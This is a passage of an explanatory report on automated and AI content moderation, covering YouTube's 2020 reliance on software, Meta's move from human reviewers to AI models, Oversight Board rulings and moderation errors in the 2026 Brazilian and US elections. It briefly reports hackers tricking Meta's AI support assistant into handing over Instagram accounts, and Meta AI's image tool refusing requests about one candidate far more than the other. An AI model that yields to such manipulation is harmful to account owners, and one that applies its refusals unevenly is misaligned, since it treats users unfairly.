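People disagreed most on posts where the panel split for similar reasons. The full method scored 0.72 at picking out the quarter of posts that divided people most, where guessing scores 0.5. Counting the votes alone scored 0.66, and the model's stated confidence scored 0.61. The full method also beat simpler methods with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M3. The advantage disappeared when all five roles had the same prompt, so asking one model the same question repeatedly is not enough.

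These scores are modest. At the setting Wawer and Chudziak chose, the method might find about 59 percent of the most disputed posts. About 41 percent of the posts it sent to people would not be among the most disputed, compared with about 75 percent for a random selection of the same size. The panel also split on 762 of the 1,000 posts, so a platform that sent every split to a person would save little work. Ordinary posts would probably divide the panel less often than posts from a hate speech collection, but a platform would still need to rank the splits and review only as many as its staff could handle.

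The signal finds posts that people dispute, which are not always the ones the model gets wrong. Yadav found that detecting each kind needs a different measure. The panel suits a platform that wants people to judge contested political speech. The method of Bachar and colleagues predicts errors, so it suits a platform that mainly wants to cut mistakes. Some human disagreement also has nothing to do with values. Raters may have differed over the post about "these people" only because they didn't know who the people were, which the rest of the thread could settle without a vote.

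A panel of models from different companies might work better, and Wawer and Chudziak suggest testing one. In Fasching and Lelkes's comparison, scores varied more for sentences about ideological groups than for sentences about race or sexual orientation. A mixed panel would therefore probably disagree more on political posts, where a platform has the most reason to want human review.

When one model plays all five roles, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. People disagreed quite often about the 41 posts on which the roles gave similar reasons and verdicts, even though these posts would be the natural candidates for automatic decisions. The roles also share the model's gaps in knowledge, so if it cannot understand an Amharic pun, all five are likely to misread it in the same way and reach the same wrong verdict. The post would then be decided without an Amharic speaker seeing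 it.

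## What happened when platforms withdrew human reviewers: YouTube in 2020, Meta from 2025

Tests on collected posts cannot show what happens to users when a platform takes its human reviewers away. YouTube did this abruptly in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and by September it had decided to bring many reviewers back. Meta acted by choice and in stages. In 2025 it made its software remove less content, and since early 2026 it has been moving review work from people to AI models.

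### YouTube's wider net

Before the pandemic, YouTube's software flagged videos that might break the rules for human reviewers, who cleared millions of them every quarter. When COVID-19 forced the company to send many reviewers home, it let the software remove many videos without review, knowing that some would be harmless. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the alternative was to remove only what the remaining reviewers could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more violations online. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy.

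In the terms of the earlier worked example, YouTube could no longer send most videos in the deferral band to human reviewers. It had to either remove them or leave them up, and it leaned toward removing them.

YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter of 2020, up from 6.1 million in the first (Tubefilter, 2020). This was an 87 percent increase, although YouTube said the number had more than doubled. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives the counts for extremism and appeals.

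| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Videos removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,500 | 161,000 |

Reinstatements almost quadrupled. If the appeals YouTube would have received anyway kept succeeding at the old rate, its own reviewers reversed the software's decision in about 120,000 of the 159,000 additional appeals, or three in four.

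Users appealed against fewer than 3 percent of removals, so the software's error rate on the other videos is unknown, and the 161,000 reinstated videos are a minimum count of wrongful removals. Reviewers normally cleared millions of flagged videos a quarter. If the software removed just one million videos that they would have cleared, wrongful removals would be about six times the number reinstated. But people who are sure they broke no rule are more likely to appeal, so the appeals don't show that half of all removals were mistakes.

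YouTube's precautions also affected the figures. It generally gave no strike for a video that software had removed without review, so the owner had less reason to appeal. It also put extra resources into appeals, and less hurried reviewers may reinstate more videos. In June 2020, YouTube changed how it counted appeals, according to its list of revisions to its enforcement reports. The two quarters in the table probably use the same method, but comparisons with 2019 are unreliable.

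The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of losing reviewers, because YouTube also chose to risk removing too much rather than too little. If it had removed only what people could check, removals would have fallen and more violations would have stayed up. YouTube published no estimate of how many violations its broader automated removals caught that reviewers would have missed, so the benefit is as hard to measure as the damage.

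The figures also give little information about political speech. About three quarters of the videos that YouTube removed that quarter fell under child safety, spam or nudity, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Violent extremism is the category with the clearest political stakes, and removals there more than tripled. Footage of an atrocity can look the same whether a militant posts it to boast or a witness posts it as evidence. In 2019 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, published a paper with Witness and Syrian Archive on how rules against extremist content, and their automated enforcement, affect the documentation of human rights abuses (EFF, 2026). YouTube did not report how many of the 921,000 videos it removed for violent extremism documented such abuses.

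In September 2020 YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing more reviewers back. YouTube had found that its software removed too much borderline content, according to Alex Barker and Hannah Murphy's article, quoted in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020). Mohan said that people made "more nuanced" decisions on hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment (reposted in Low, 2020). Context matters a great deal in all three areas, so his explanation supports the argument for deferral. But he was talking about the classifiers of 2020, and today's language models can use context that those classifiers ignored.

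### Meta removes less

Facebook also relied more on automation during the pandemic. EFF warned in April 2020 that platforms should treat such measures as temporary, and it now says they became permanent. By the end of 2024, Meta was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). That estimate excluded its actions against large spam attacks.

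In January 2025 Meta announced that it would rely less on automated moderation. Its software would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud, and Meta would mostly wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones. It audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes while it improved them. It raised the thresholds of others and, in some cases, required several layers of review before a removal.

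Meta tracked the results in later reports. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) covers the United States, and *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first worldwide figures for precision.

| Period | What Meta reported about mistakes | Violent and graphic content, as a share of views on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | One or two in ten removals possibly wrong | 0.06–0.07% |
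| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes cut by half | About 0.09% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% since the changes began | Higher again |
| Third quarter of 2025 | About one in ten removals wrong | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Steady, except that a bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About one in eleven removals wrong on Facebook | 0.20–0.21% |

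Violent and graphic content roughly tripled as a share of views on Facebook between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2026. Someone who looks at 200 posts a day would have seen about one such post a week at the start of that period and one every two or three days by the end. Bullying and harassment on Facebook also rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to 0.07–0.08 percent. Meta described the prevalence of most other violations as largely unchanged.

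It is hard to tell how much of the increase in violent content came from the new policy. Meta attributed the rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its changes to reduce mistakes, so the policy had some effect. In the third quarter, it mainly credited new training for the people who label the samples, which affects the measurement but not what users see. According to Meta's report on the end of the year, the fall in that period came after the company adjusted its detection software. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that Meta presented the first results as a success.

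SMEX argues that mistakes fell because Meta was looking for fewer violations, and it is at least partly right. In the invented example near the start, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 with the same classifier cut wrongful removals from 80 to 15, a drop of 81 percent, but raised missed violations from 100 to 215. A large fall in mistakes therefore doesn't prove that the software got better at judging posts, though the users whose harmless posts stayed up still benefited.

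Meta's figures are also hard to combine into one trend. Particle's *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* relays a claim that weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 90 percent worldwide by the third quarter of 2025. It also relays a count of wrongful removals for that quarter of at least 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day combined. If this was what remained after a 90 percent fall, Meta would earlier have been making about 5.7 million mistakes a day. At one or two mistakes in ten removals, it would have been removing roughly 28 to 57 million items a day, a lot more than "millions" suggests. The figures probably count different kinds of removal, since the estimate for December 2024 excluded spam attacks.

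None of the summaries separates borderline posts from clear ones, or reports mistakes by political viewpoint.

### From reviewers to models

Meta began testing language models on its Community Standards in early 2025. By May, it said the models were starting to outperform people in some policy areas. It also used them to take posts out of the queue for human review when they were highly confident that a post broke no rule. This saves reviewers from reading harmless posts, but if a model is confidently wrong about a coded insult, no reviewer will see it.

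In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years, replacing its current methods wherever the new systems consistently did better (Meta, 2026). It would rely less on outside vendors, which employ many of its reviewers. People would still design and evaluate the systems and make the most complex decisions. The company wrote that AI does not replace human judgment but "helps us apply it more consistently across billions of pieces of content".

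That sentence is most convincing where people already agree on the judgment. If nearly everyone would call a fake shop a scam, software that treats every fake shop alike is applying a shared view. But when reviewers disagree about a political insult, there is no single human judgment to apply, so consistent software applies one side's reading to every copy.

All the test results in the announcement come from the easier kind of case. The new systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80 percent, and one of them reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7 percent. They also caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Meta gave no results for hate speech, violent political rhetoric or news about armed groups,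 although it said the systems can adapt to slang, code words and cultural nuance.

A few days later the four co-chairs of the Oversight Board responded in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users, more help for neglected languages and less exposure of reviewers to horrific material. They warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humor and coded language, and that safeguards must keep up with sudden crises. They also asked Meta to publish its test results across cultures and conflict zones, which would fill much of the gap in the March figures.

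Hutchinson, citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta plans to raise AI's share of review tasks from half in June to 90 percent by the end of the year, which would cut the human share by four fifths. If 15 percent of review tasks involved borderline posts, software would handle a third of those posts even if human reviewers handled nothing else. In practice, software would handle more than a third, because no known method reliably identifies contested posts. The panel of AI moderators that Wawer and Chudziak tested might find about 59 percent of the most disputed ones.

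*Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, treated biased enforcement as a possible harm of the change rather than one that had already happened. In November, though, Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI systems were wrongly taking down posts. Some teams had lost a third or even half of their staff, according to Harrison Dupré, and one employee who tried to raise a problem found that whole teams no longer existed.

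### What the 13 percent leaves out

Meta's main reply to its critics is that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 percent more violations. If reviewers removed 1,000 posts and were right about 900 of them, then on Meta's figures the AI would remove 990 violations and 87 harmless posts, raising precision from 90 to about 92 percent. That would be a modest improvement in both wrongful removals and missed violations, at a lower cost.

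But an average over all posts can hide a decline on the difficult ones. In the invented example below, human reviewers and an AI system both review 10,000 posts, 1,000 of which are borderline.

| | Mistakes on 9,000 clear posts | Mistakes on 1,000 borderline posts | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| AI system | 420 | 450 | 870 |

An AI could make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers overall and still make 50 percent more on borderline posts. It could just as easily do better on those posts, since a good language model may understand a long thread better than a contractor who has a minute to read it. Meta's own tests suggest that the gains are uneven. If the 13 percent includes adult sexual solicitation, where mistakes fell by over 60 percent, the average improvement in the other categories must be smaller than 13 percent, and in some the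 AI may be doing worse than people.

Averages across languages can mislead in the same way. According to internal Meta documents leaked by Frances Haugen and cited by EFF, the company's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 percent of the time. This appears to mean that most of what it deleted in Arabic was harmless. The figure is about six years old and doesn't cover the new models, but it shows how poor results can be for one language and one rule on a platform whose overall record looks respectable.

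Meta could answer part of this question with data it already collects. The posts in its precision samples that needed a third vote to break a tie are borderline cases. If Meta reported separately how often AI and human reviewers match the final label on those posts, outsiders would know much more, even though a single vote decided each label.

Meta's prevalence estimates may also become less independent of its enforcement. Meta said in March that it was beginning to use AI to help estimate prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. If the enforcement and measurement models both miss the same violations, such as those in an unfamiliar dialect, those violations will not appear in the figures.

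### Banned accounts and appeals that nobody seems to read

In March 2026, Meta notified Camille Hanson that it intended to delete her Facebook and Instagram accounts, saying she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. She and her husband, who live in Portugal, earned their living by teaching English through the accounts, which had nearly a million followers. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. Constantin, who relates the case from a New York Times investigation, also describes Athenia Rodney, who has led the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. After hackers took over her accounts, Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

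More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. The petition shows that many users are angry, but not how often Meta bans people wrongly. Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the company's older tools had banned all five accounts that the Times asked about. If so, these cases are evidence against the appeals process, which is supposed to catch mistakes whichever tool made them, but not against the new models.

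Meta said in March that people would keep "a key role" in appeals over disabled accounts. That may be true even if people review only some of the appeals, and users who received a rejection like Hanson's cannot tell whether a person made the decision. Automated support also carries security risks. In the spring, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to Instagram accounts. Hutchinson puts the number at about 20,000 and Constantin at 34,000.

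A wrongful ban does more harm than a wrongful removal. If it is given a weight of 40, instead of the 4 that the earlier worked example gave a wrongful removal, and all else stays the same, the deferral band runs from about 0.81 to 0.985, so software should ban an account by itself only when it is almost certain. YouTube followed a similar principle in 2020, when it withheld strikes for most videos that no person had reviewed. Meta has also softened some of its lesser penalties. By August 2025, users had cleared more than two million strikes through a short course offered for a first minor strike, and nearly half of those who answered a question about it said they hadn't known the rule.

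### The Oversight Board's first case on a permanent ban

In June 2026 the Oversight Board ruled for the first time on a permanent account ban, in a pilot that extended its work beyond individual posts. Meta had referred its 2025 ban of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, and the Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) agreed with the ban. Two of the account's posts put a bullseye over a journalist's face, and the Board considered them credible threats to shoot her. Other posts called her a "whore", used an anti-gay slur about politicians and demanded that a couple be deported because of their supposed religion.

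Neither threat was borderline, which makes the delay more troubling. Meta did not review either one promptly. The journalist had to complain to Meta employees she knew, and they had to raise the matter twice before anyone dealt with the threats. The Board pointed out that a user without such contacts would have had no recourse. An employee told the Guardian that after the cuts described in November, even people who knew someone at Meta were finding it hard to reach anybody who could help.

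The Board also criticized how Meta treats the people it bans. According to one of Meta's public pages, a 30-day restriction may follow five strikes, while according to another it takes ten. On Instagram, Meta's only account restriction short of a permanent ban is to stop the account from broadcasting live, a feature open to accounts with more than 1,000 followers. Meta had restricted this account that way ten times, with little apparent effect on a user whose offending posts weren't live broadcasts.

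More than 750 people sent in comments that met the Board's conditions. Many said that Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said that hackers had used their accounts, or that software seemed to have decided everything, including the appeal. Comments like these come mostly from people with a grievance, so they cannot establish an error rate. But they match the complaints that the Board says it has received from banned users since 2020 and has no power to take up as appeals.

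Some of the Board's reasoning applies to any attempt to make moderation more consistent. Reviewers who follow very detailed instructions may apply them mechanically and miss real threats, while reviewers with wide discretion may reach different verdicts on the same facts. The Board suggested a more detailed framework that still lets reviewers consider context. It also said that banned users should be able to explain themselves in writing and learn what part automation played, and that platforms should prioritize human review in edge cases. Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered these as principles for the industry and made no formal recommendations. Meta welcomed the ruling and promised to review the Board's proposals, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

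EFF goes further and wants people to decide every appeal, whether software or a person made the original decision. The number of reviewers this would require varies greatly by platform. YouTube received 325,000 appeals over three months in spring 2020. If each reviewer decided 200 a day, about 25 people could have handled them all, though long videos would require more. In February 2024 Meta received more than seven million appeals about hate speech alone, which would have kept around 1,700 people busy for the whole month at the same pace. Meta probably receives far fewer appeals over banned accounts than over removed posts, and a wrongful ban does more damage, so it would make sense to guarantee human review for bans first.

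### A faked video that nobody reviewed

Cutting human review can also leave harmful posts online. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a short, realistic video of a Labour Party councillor in Scotland, apparently made with AI. It showed her saying that refugees were welcome even if they raped local women, because white people do that too. The album containing the video received more than 5,000 views. The councillor and another person reported the video, but Meta's systems did not prioritize it for human review. Both appealed, but again nobody at Meta reviewed it, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026).

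For less severe violations, a report is now often the only route to a reviewer. Meta's review queue favors fast-spreading posts, so a local politician's reports tend to get lower priority because most of her audience lives in one area. The councillor could also have told a reviewer that she had never said the words in the video, which no software could have learned from the video alone.

Human review might still have left the video up. When the Board selected the case, people at Meta reviewed the video and concluded that it broke no rule and didn't need a label identifying it as AI-generated. Meta read the video as an allegation against some refugees. A majority of the Board thought it accused refugees as a group of serious crime, which Meta's hateful conduct rules prohibit, and ordered its removal in September 2026. A minority thought the video attacked the councillor's supposed opinions,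 and that political speech deserved a higher threshold for removal.

The members also disagreed about what Meta should have done if the video had not been hate speech. Most favored leaving it up with a prominent "High Risk AI" label, some preferred a milder label, and others would have removed it as misinformation. A label would have made clear to voters that the councillor hadn't said it and left the user's criticism of immigration online, reducing the harm with less risk of suppressing one side of the argument than removing the video.

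The review came about ten months after the post, long after most people who would ever see the video had seen it. Nobody had made an earlier decision for Meta's employees to defend or correct. *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* (Bell, 2026) reported that the Board called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asked the company to prioritize user reports of AI-generated content. With AI due to take over most of the remaining review tasks by the end of the year, Meta would have to reserve some of its shrinking human capacity for such reports, or trust a model to judge videos like this one, on which its own staff and the Board disagreed.

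## The 2026 elections in Brazil and the United States

The Scottish councillor waited about ten months for a final decision, but even a day is too long for a candidate in the last weeks of a campaign. In the autumn of 2026, Meta wrongly restricted political accounts in Brazil and the United States shortly before people voted. Most of these were not borderline cases. A person checking the accounts could have seen that they belonged to a president's campaign, a protest coalition and a Senate candidate. But software restricted them before anyone checked, and the people affected suspected Meta of helping their opponents.

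### Brazil, from September to the November ruling

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the Workers' Party was seeking another term. His main opponent was Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, whose father, Jair Bolsonaro, had been president before him. On September 23, eleven days before the first round of voting, Meta stopped Lula's campaign page from running political ads. According to *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions* (Martins, 2026), Meta said that "some of its activities don't follow our rules" but did not identify the activities or the rules. The party appealed, and Meta lifted the restriction.

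That morning Meta had also taken down the Instagram profile of Revelando Brasil, a project run by a weekly podcast and two other independent news organizations. A day earlier, the profile had posted a video about alleged links between Flávio Bolsonaro and political scandals. Meta told the project only that the video broke its guidelines. After a public outcry, Meta restored the profile that afternoon and apologized. By the next morning, Revelando Brasil's two short Instagram videos had nearly 25 million views, so the takedown may have increased their audience.

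Bolsonaro won the first round on October 4 by 47 percent to 45. On October 10 Lula's campaign complained to the Superior Electoral Court, accusing Meta of favoring Bolsonaro through biased algorithms and restrictions in its AI tools. Federal prosecutors opened their own inquiry on October 14. The next day the court ordered Meta to treat the two candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day.

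The court found Meta's first response insufficient, and on October 19 it gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate. Meta's reply listed 17 measures, including a promise of human review within two hours for any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Morales (2026) reported in *Brazil Prosecutors Sue Meta Over Bans* that federal prosecutors sued Meta on October 21 to stop arbitrary bans and cuts in reach. Lula won the runoff on October 25 with 51.8 percent of the valid votes.

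On November 10, sixteen days after the runoff, the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais, made up of three days at 500,000 and six at 1 million, according to Macia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas*. Marco Aurélio Bellizze, the judge in charge of the case, said that Meta had answered late and incompletely, replaced the court's deadlines with its own, and submitted reports in English and generic statements that made its claims hard to check. Maia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão sobre eleições*, gives the same grounds.

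The court did not find that Meta had tried to tilt the election. Bellizze said such a finding would require strong proof of intent, which the parties would have to produce in a separate proceeding. The court also refused to raise the fine to 10 million reais. Meta reported revenue of $201 billion for the previous year, so it takes in the amount of the fine about every four minutes.

### Whether the errors favored one candidate

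The clearest evidence of unequal treatment came from Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. *Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil’s Runoff Presidential Election* (Dias, 2026) reports that when people in Brazil asked for an image with "Flávio" and 22, his party's ballot number, Meta AI made one using the candidate's real photograph, but it refused to make an image of Lula. It also reports that users outside Brazil could get images of Lula, which suggests that Meta had blocked such images only in Brazil.

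Figures that Meta gave the court confirm the gap. Its tool refused 98.1 percent of requests for images related to Lula and 24.7 percent of requests for images supporting Bolsonaro, which means it fulfilled the Bolsonaro requests about 40 times as often. The requests may not be typical, because many people were probably testing the tool after the story spread, but that could hardly explain such a large difference.

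Meta said it was taking steps to stop the tool from making such images of either candidate, so it evidently meant to block both. The filter blocked almost all requests for images of Lula but missed three quarters of those for Bolsonaro. It may have recognized a famous president more reliably than a senator. The difference could therefore have been unintentional, but it still let Bolsonaro's supporters make free campaign pictures that Lula's supporters could not. Bellizze accepted that Meta had taken steps to narrow the gap but said the company had not proved that it treated the candidates identically.

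Other parts of the complaint are weaker. Lula's campaign said that Bolsonaro's videos received 2.6 times as many views as Lula's, although Bolsonaro had fewer followers. Meta admitted a fault in how Instagram counted views and said that the fault affected users worldwide. Some of the gap could also be genuine, since Bolsonaro had just won the first round and views don't rise in proportion to followers.

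The campaign also pointed out that Meta's automatic translation had turned the comment "Flávio futuro presidiário!!", which calls him a future prisoner, into "Flávio future president!!" The Portuguese words for prisoner and president look alike, so a translation model could easily confuse them. A simple check for bias would have been to post the same comment about Lula, who spent 580 days in prison on convictions that the courts later annulled. If the translation also called him a future president, the error would not depend on the candidate.

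CTRL+Z, a nonprofit that Dias directs, collected more than 1,100 reports of blocked accounts, restricted features and sudden drops in reach. Over 90 percent came from Lula's supporters. Like the reports that Human Rights Watch gathered about Palestine, these came from people who chose to respond, so they don't show how often Meta restricted each side. Some of the mistakes sound serious, though, such as when Meta's systems mistook activists' posts for child abuse material or terrorism.

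Meta told the New York Times that "minor technical issues are being spun into a political narrative". *Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias* (Morales, 2026) reports that Meta also said about 70 percent of its measures against Lula's accounts followed court orders, and admitted that his advertising was shut down for an hour. A platform has to obey court orders, so the court-ordered measures are poor evidence of bias at Meta. To judge the rest, we would need the same breakdown for Bolsonaro. Suppose Meta took 100 measures against Lula's accounts, 70 of them under court orders, and 40 against Bolsonaro's, 35 of them under court orders. The 70 percent figure would be true, but Meta would have taken 30 measures against Lula on its own initiative and 5 against Bolsonaro.

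Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate and that this undermined Meta's technical explanation for them. This doesn't follow, because technical faults often depend on things that differ between candidates, such as how well a filter recognizes their faces. According to Wallace, the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta's staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. That is good evidence of an unequal effect, but it doesn't establish a motive.

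Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. Both complaints could be right, since Meta makes enough mistakes to harm both campaigns. But Bolsonaro's campaign had a reason to deny that Meta was helping it, whether or not Meta had harmed it.

Some complaints were about material Meta had failed to stop. Lula's lawyers objected to ads paid for from abroad and to attack ads made with AI, according to Richter's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições* (2026). Folha had reported in September that American right-wing influencers were paying to promote posts showing Bolsonaro ahead on Polymarket, a betting site that Brazil prohibits. In August, Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) described an experiment in which Meta failed to catch ads containing election disinformation on Facebook. Easing the checks on political advertising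 would have protected Lula's campaign page but might also have let more of these ads through.

### What equal treatment would require

ABC News' *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally* (2026) compares the Brazilian case with a 2019 German precedent, in which a court made Facebook restore a blocked political page to protect political equality. Anyone can see whether a page has been restored, but compliance with the Brazilian order is much harder to check, because "equal" could mean the same rules, the same rate of mistakes or the same reach.

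A court can't sensibly demand equal reach, because reach depends on how many people want to watch a video. Equal rules are achievable but would not have prevented the problem with the image generator. Meta apparently meant to apply one rule to both candidates there, but Bellizze judged it by the results.

Equal results are hard to guarantee when there are only two campaigns and few errors. If six wrongful restrictions fell on the campaigns at random, each campaign would get three only 31 percent of the time, and one campaign would get at least five 22 percent of the time. A court that required equal results could therefore punish a neutral company for bad luck, or miss a biased one. Requiring the same safeguards for both campaigns and a full record of every error would be more practical. Where there are thousands of cases, as with the image requests, the court can also compare the rates.

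### The No Kings suspension

On October 17 the No Kings coalition held protests across the United States and encouraged people to vote early in the November 3 midterms. It counted nearly 3,000 events. Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account at about 1:30 p.m. New York time, at the height of the protests. The account was invisible for about 90 minutes, and the organizers regained full access at 5:33 p.m.

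That day Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, called the suspension "clearly" an error and said that unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting had set off an automated system. The next day he said engineers had found that the cause was instead how fast the account was reading. A tool from Anthropic's Claude had been opening profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts at roughly four times the normal rate, according to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026). Meta's system mistook the account for a bot.

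An explanation can reasonably change once engineers examine the records, but Stone didn't identify the tool, its operator or its purpose. The coalition said his explanation didn't "add up". It had also received reports that other posts about No Kings and early voting were restricted or hard to find, and the reading speed of one account can't explain those.

If Stone's second account is right, the software reacted to behavior rather than to No Kings' beliefs. Platforms use behavioral triggers, such as how many pages an account opens per minute, because bots and hijacked accounts can post ordinary text. These filters are useful in elections. Romania annulled a presidential election in 2024 after networks of hidden bots on TikTok had boosted a pro-Russian candidate.

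The suspension was a poor response to what triggered it. If a tool is reading too fast, a platform can slow it down or disconnect it and leave the account's posts online. Hiding the posts makes more sense if hackers may have taken over the account and could scam its followers, but a platform can often check for that in other ways, such as asking the owner to log in again. Meta says an automated review restored the account about an hour later. If software could tell by then that the account was genuine, Meta should have run that check before suspending it.

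### Why bot filters hit campaigns on their busiest days

Campaigns and protest movements do a month's worth of online activity in a few hours, as volunteers post from many places, staff search hashtags for trouble, and supporters reply in the thousands. A filter that detects sudden bursts of activity is therefore most likely to mistake an organization for a bot on the day the organization most needs its account.

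The invented figures below assume that a platform suspends every account above a fixed activity limit.

| | Ordinary day | Day of a large protest |
|---|---|---|
| Bots above the limit | 990 | 990 |
| Genuine organizations above the limit | 10 | 200 |
| Precision | 99% | 83% |

The software and the limit are the same on both days, but the number of wrongful suspensions is 20 times higher during the protest. With five such days in a year, annual precision would still be 98.7 percent, so the company's yearly figures would hardly show the problem. All the additional mistakes on a given day would fall on the movement that was protesting. Over several years, the left and the right might be affected about equally, but each would lose accounts during its own protests, when it most needed them.

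Advertising may work in the same way. Companies that look for fraud often treat a sudden jump in spending as suspicious, and campaigns spend much more as voting approaches. Meta restricted Lula's advertising accounts under its fraud rules but has not said publicly what triggered the restrictions.

AI assistants will probably make reading speed a less useful signal. A campaign with few staff can use an assistant to read thousands of comments, and its activity will look much like that of a spammer's bot. The two political sides might also adopt these tools at different rates, in which case a neutral speed limit would burden one side more.

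The second American case fits this pattern, though nobody has shown that the cause was the same. On the evening of October 27, seven days before the election, Angie Nixon, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida, held a rally in Osceola County, which has a large Puerto Rican community. While her staff were posting from the event, Instagram suspended Latinos Con Angie, the account her campaign had created to reach Latino voters. *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the notice cited the rules on "account integrity" and gave her until April 25, 2027 to appeal. The account was back by early the next morning, and Meta again blamed its automated systems.

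The 50501 Movement, a progressive protest group, linked the two suspensions and doubted that they were mistakes. Meta suspended both accounts in the middle of important events, which looks suspicious but doesn't show that anyone acted on purpose, because a filter that reacts to bursts of activity would produce the same timing. It is also weak evidence of intent that the best-known cases involved people on the left. If errors were equally likely to hit either side, the three errors against Lula, No Kings and Nixon would all have hit the left one time in eight, and journalists may have missed similar mistakes against less prominent conservatives.

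Meta could use records it probably already has to compare how often it wrongly suspends political organizations on their busiest days and on ordinary ones. For every suspension based on behavior, it would need the time, the trigger, the kind of account and the result of any later review. If each of the nearly 3,000 No Kings events had its own account, a wrongful suspension rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 3 wrongful suspensions, and 1 in 100 about 30.

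Meta could also look at football clubs on match days and concert promoters when tickets go on sale. If it wrongly suspended them as often as campaigns during rallies, the cause would be the burst of activity, not the politics. To test for a viewpoint effect, it could compare left-wing protests with right-wing ones of similar size.

### What outsiders could verify

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, examined how Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok had prepared for the midterms. Its report, *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026), found that the platforms had disclosed little about how their AI systems work, how the companies test them or how far they have replaced human oversight. In the United States, researchers get platform data only if a company chooses to share it, while the European Union's Digital Services Act gives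 approved researchers a legal right to data.

The report accepts that automated and crowdsourced systems can work at a greater scale, but fairly calls relying mainly on them during an election an "untested proposition". The cases in Brazil and the United States show that such systems can fail at bad moments, but we don't know how many real bots and scams they stopped in the same weeks. The Oversight Board has asked Meta for this kind of evidence since Brazil's 2022 election. It says Meta usually cites how much it has done, such as the number of accounts it removed, and publishes no measure of how well its enforcement worked.

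Different claims were open to very different amounts of checking.

| Claim | What outsiders could check | What they would need from Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI favored Bolsonaro | Anyone in Brazil could repeat the requests | Refusal rates for all requests |
| The view-counting fault was worldwide | Little, beyond the counts on display | Corrected counts for both candidates |
| About 70% of measures against Lula followed court orders | Any orders that the courts published | A full list of measures for both candidates |
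| Reading speed caused the No Kings suspension | That the account disappeared and came back | Records of the account's activity |
| People review restrictions within two hours | How long a campaign waited | Whether a person made the decision |

Outsiders could test the image generator because it responded directly to their prompts, and that test produced the firmest evidence in the dispute. The figures of 98.1 and 24.7 percent came out because a court demanded information. But the court kept the technical documents about Meta's algorithms secret, even from Lula's lawyers. The lawyers could read some of the other files at the court but could not copy them.

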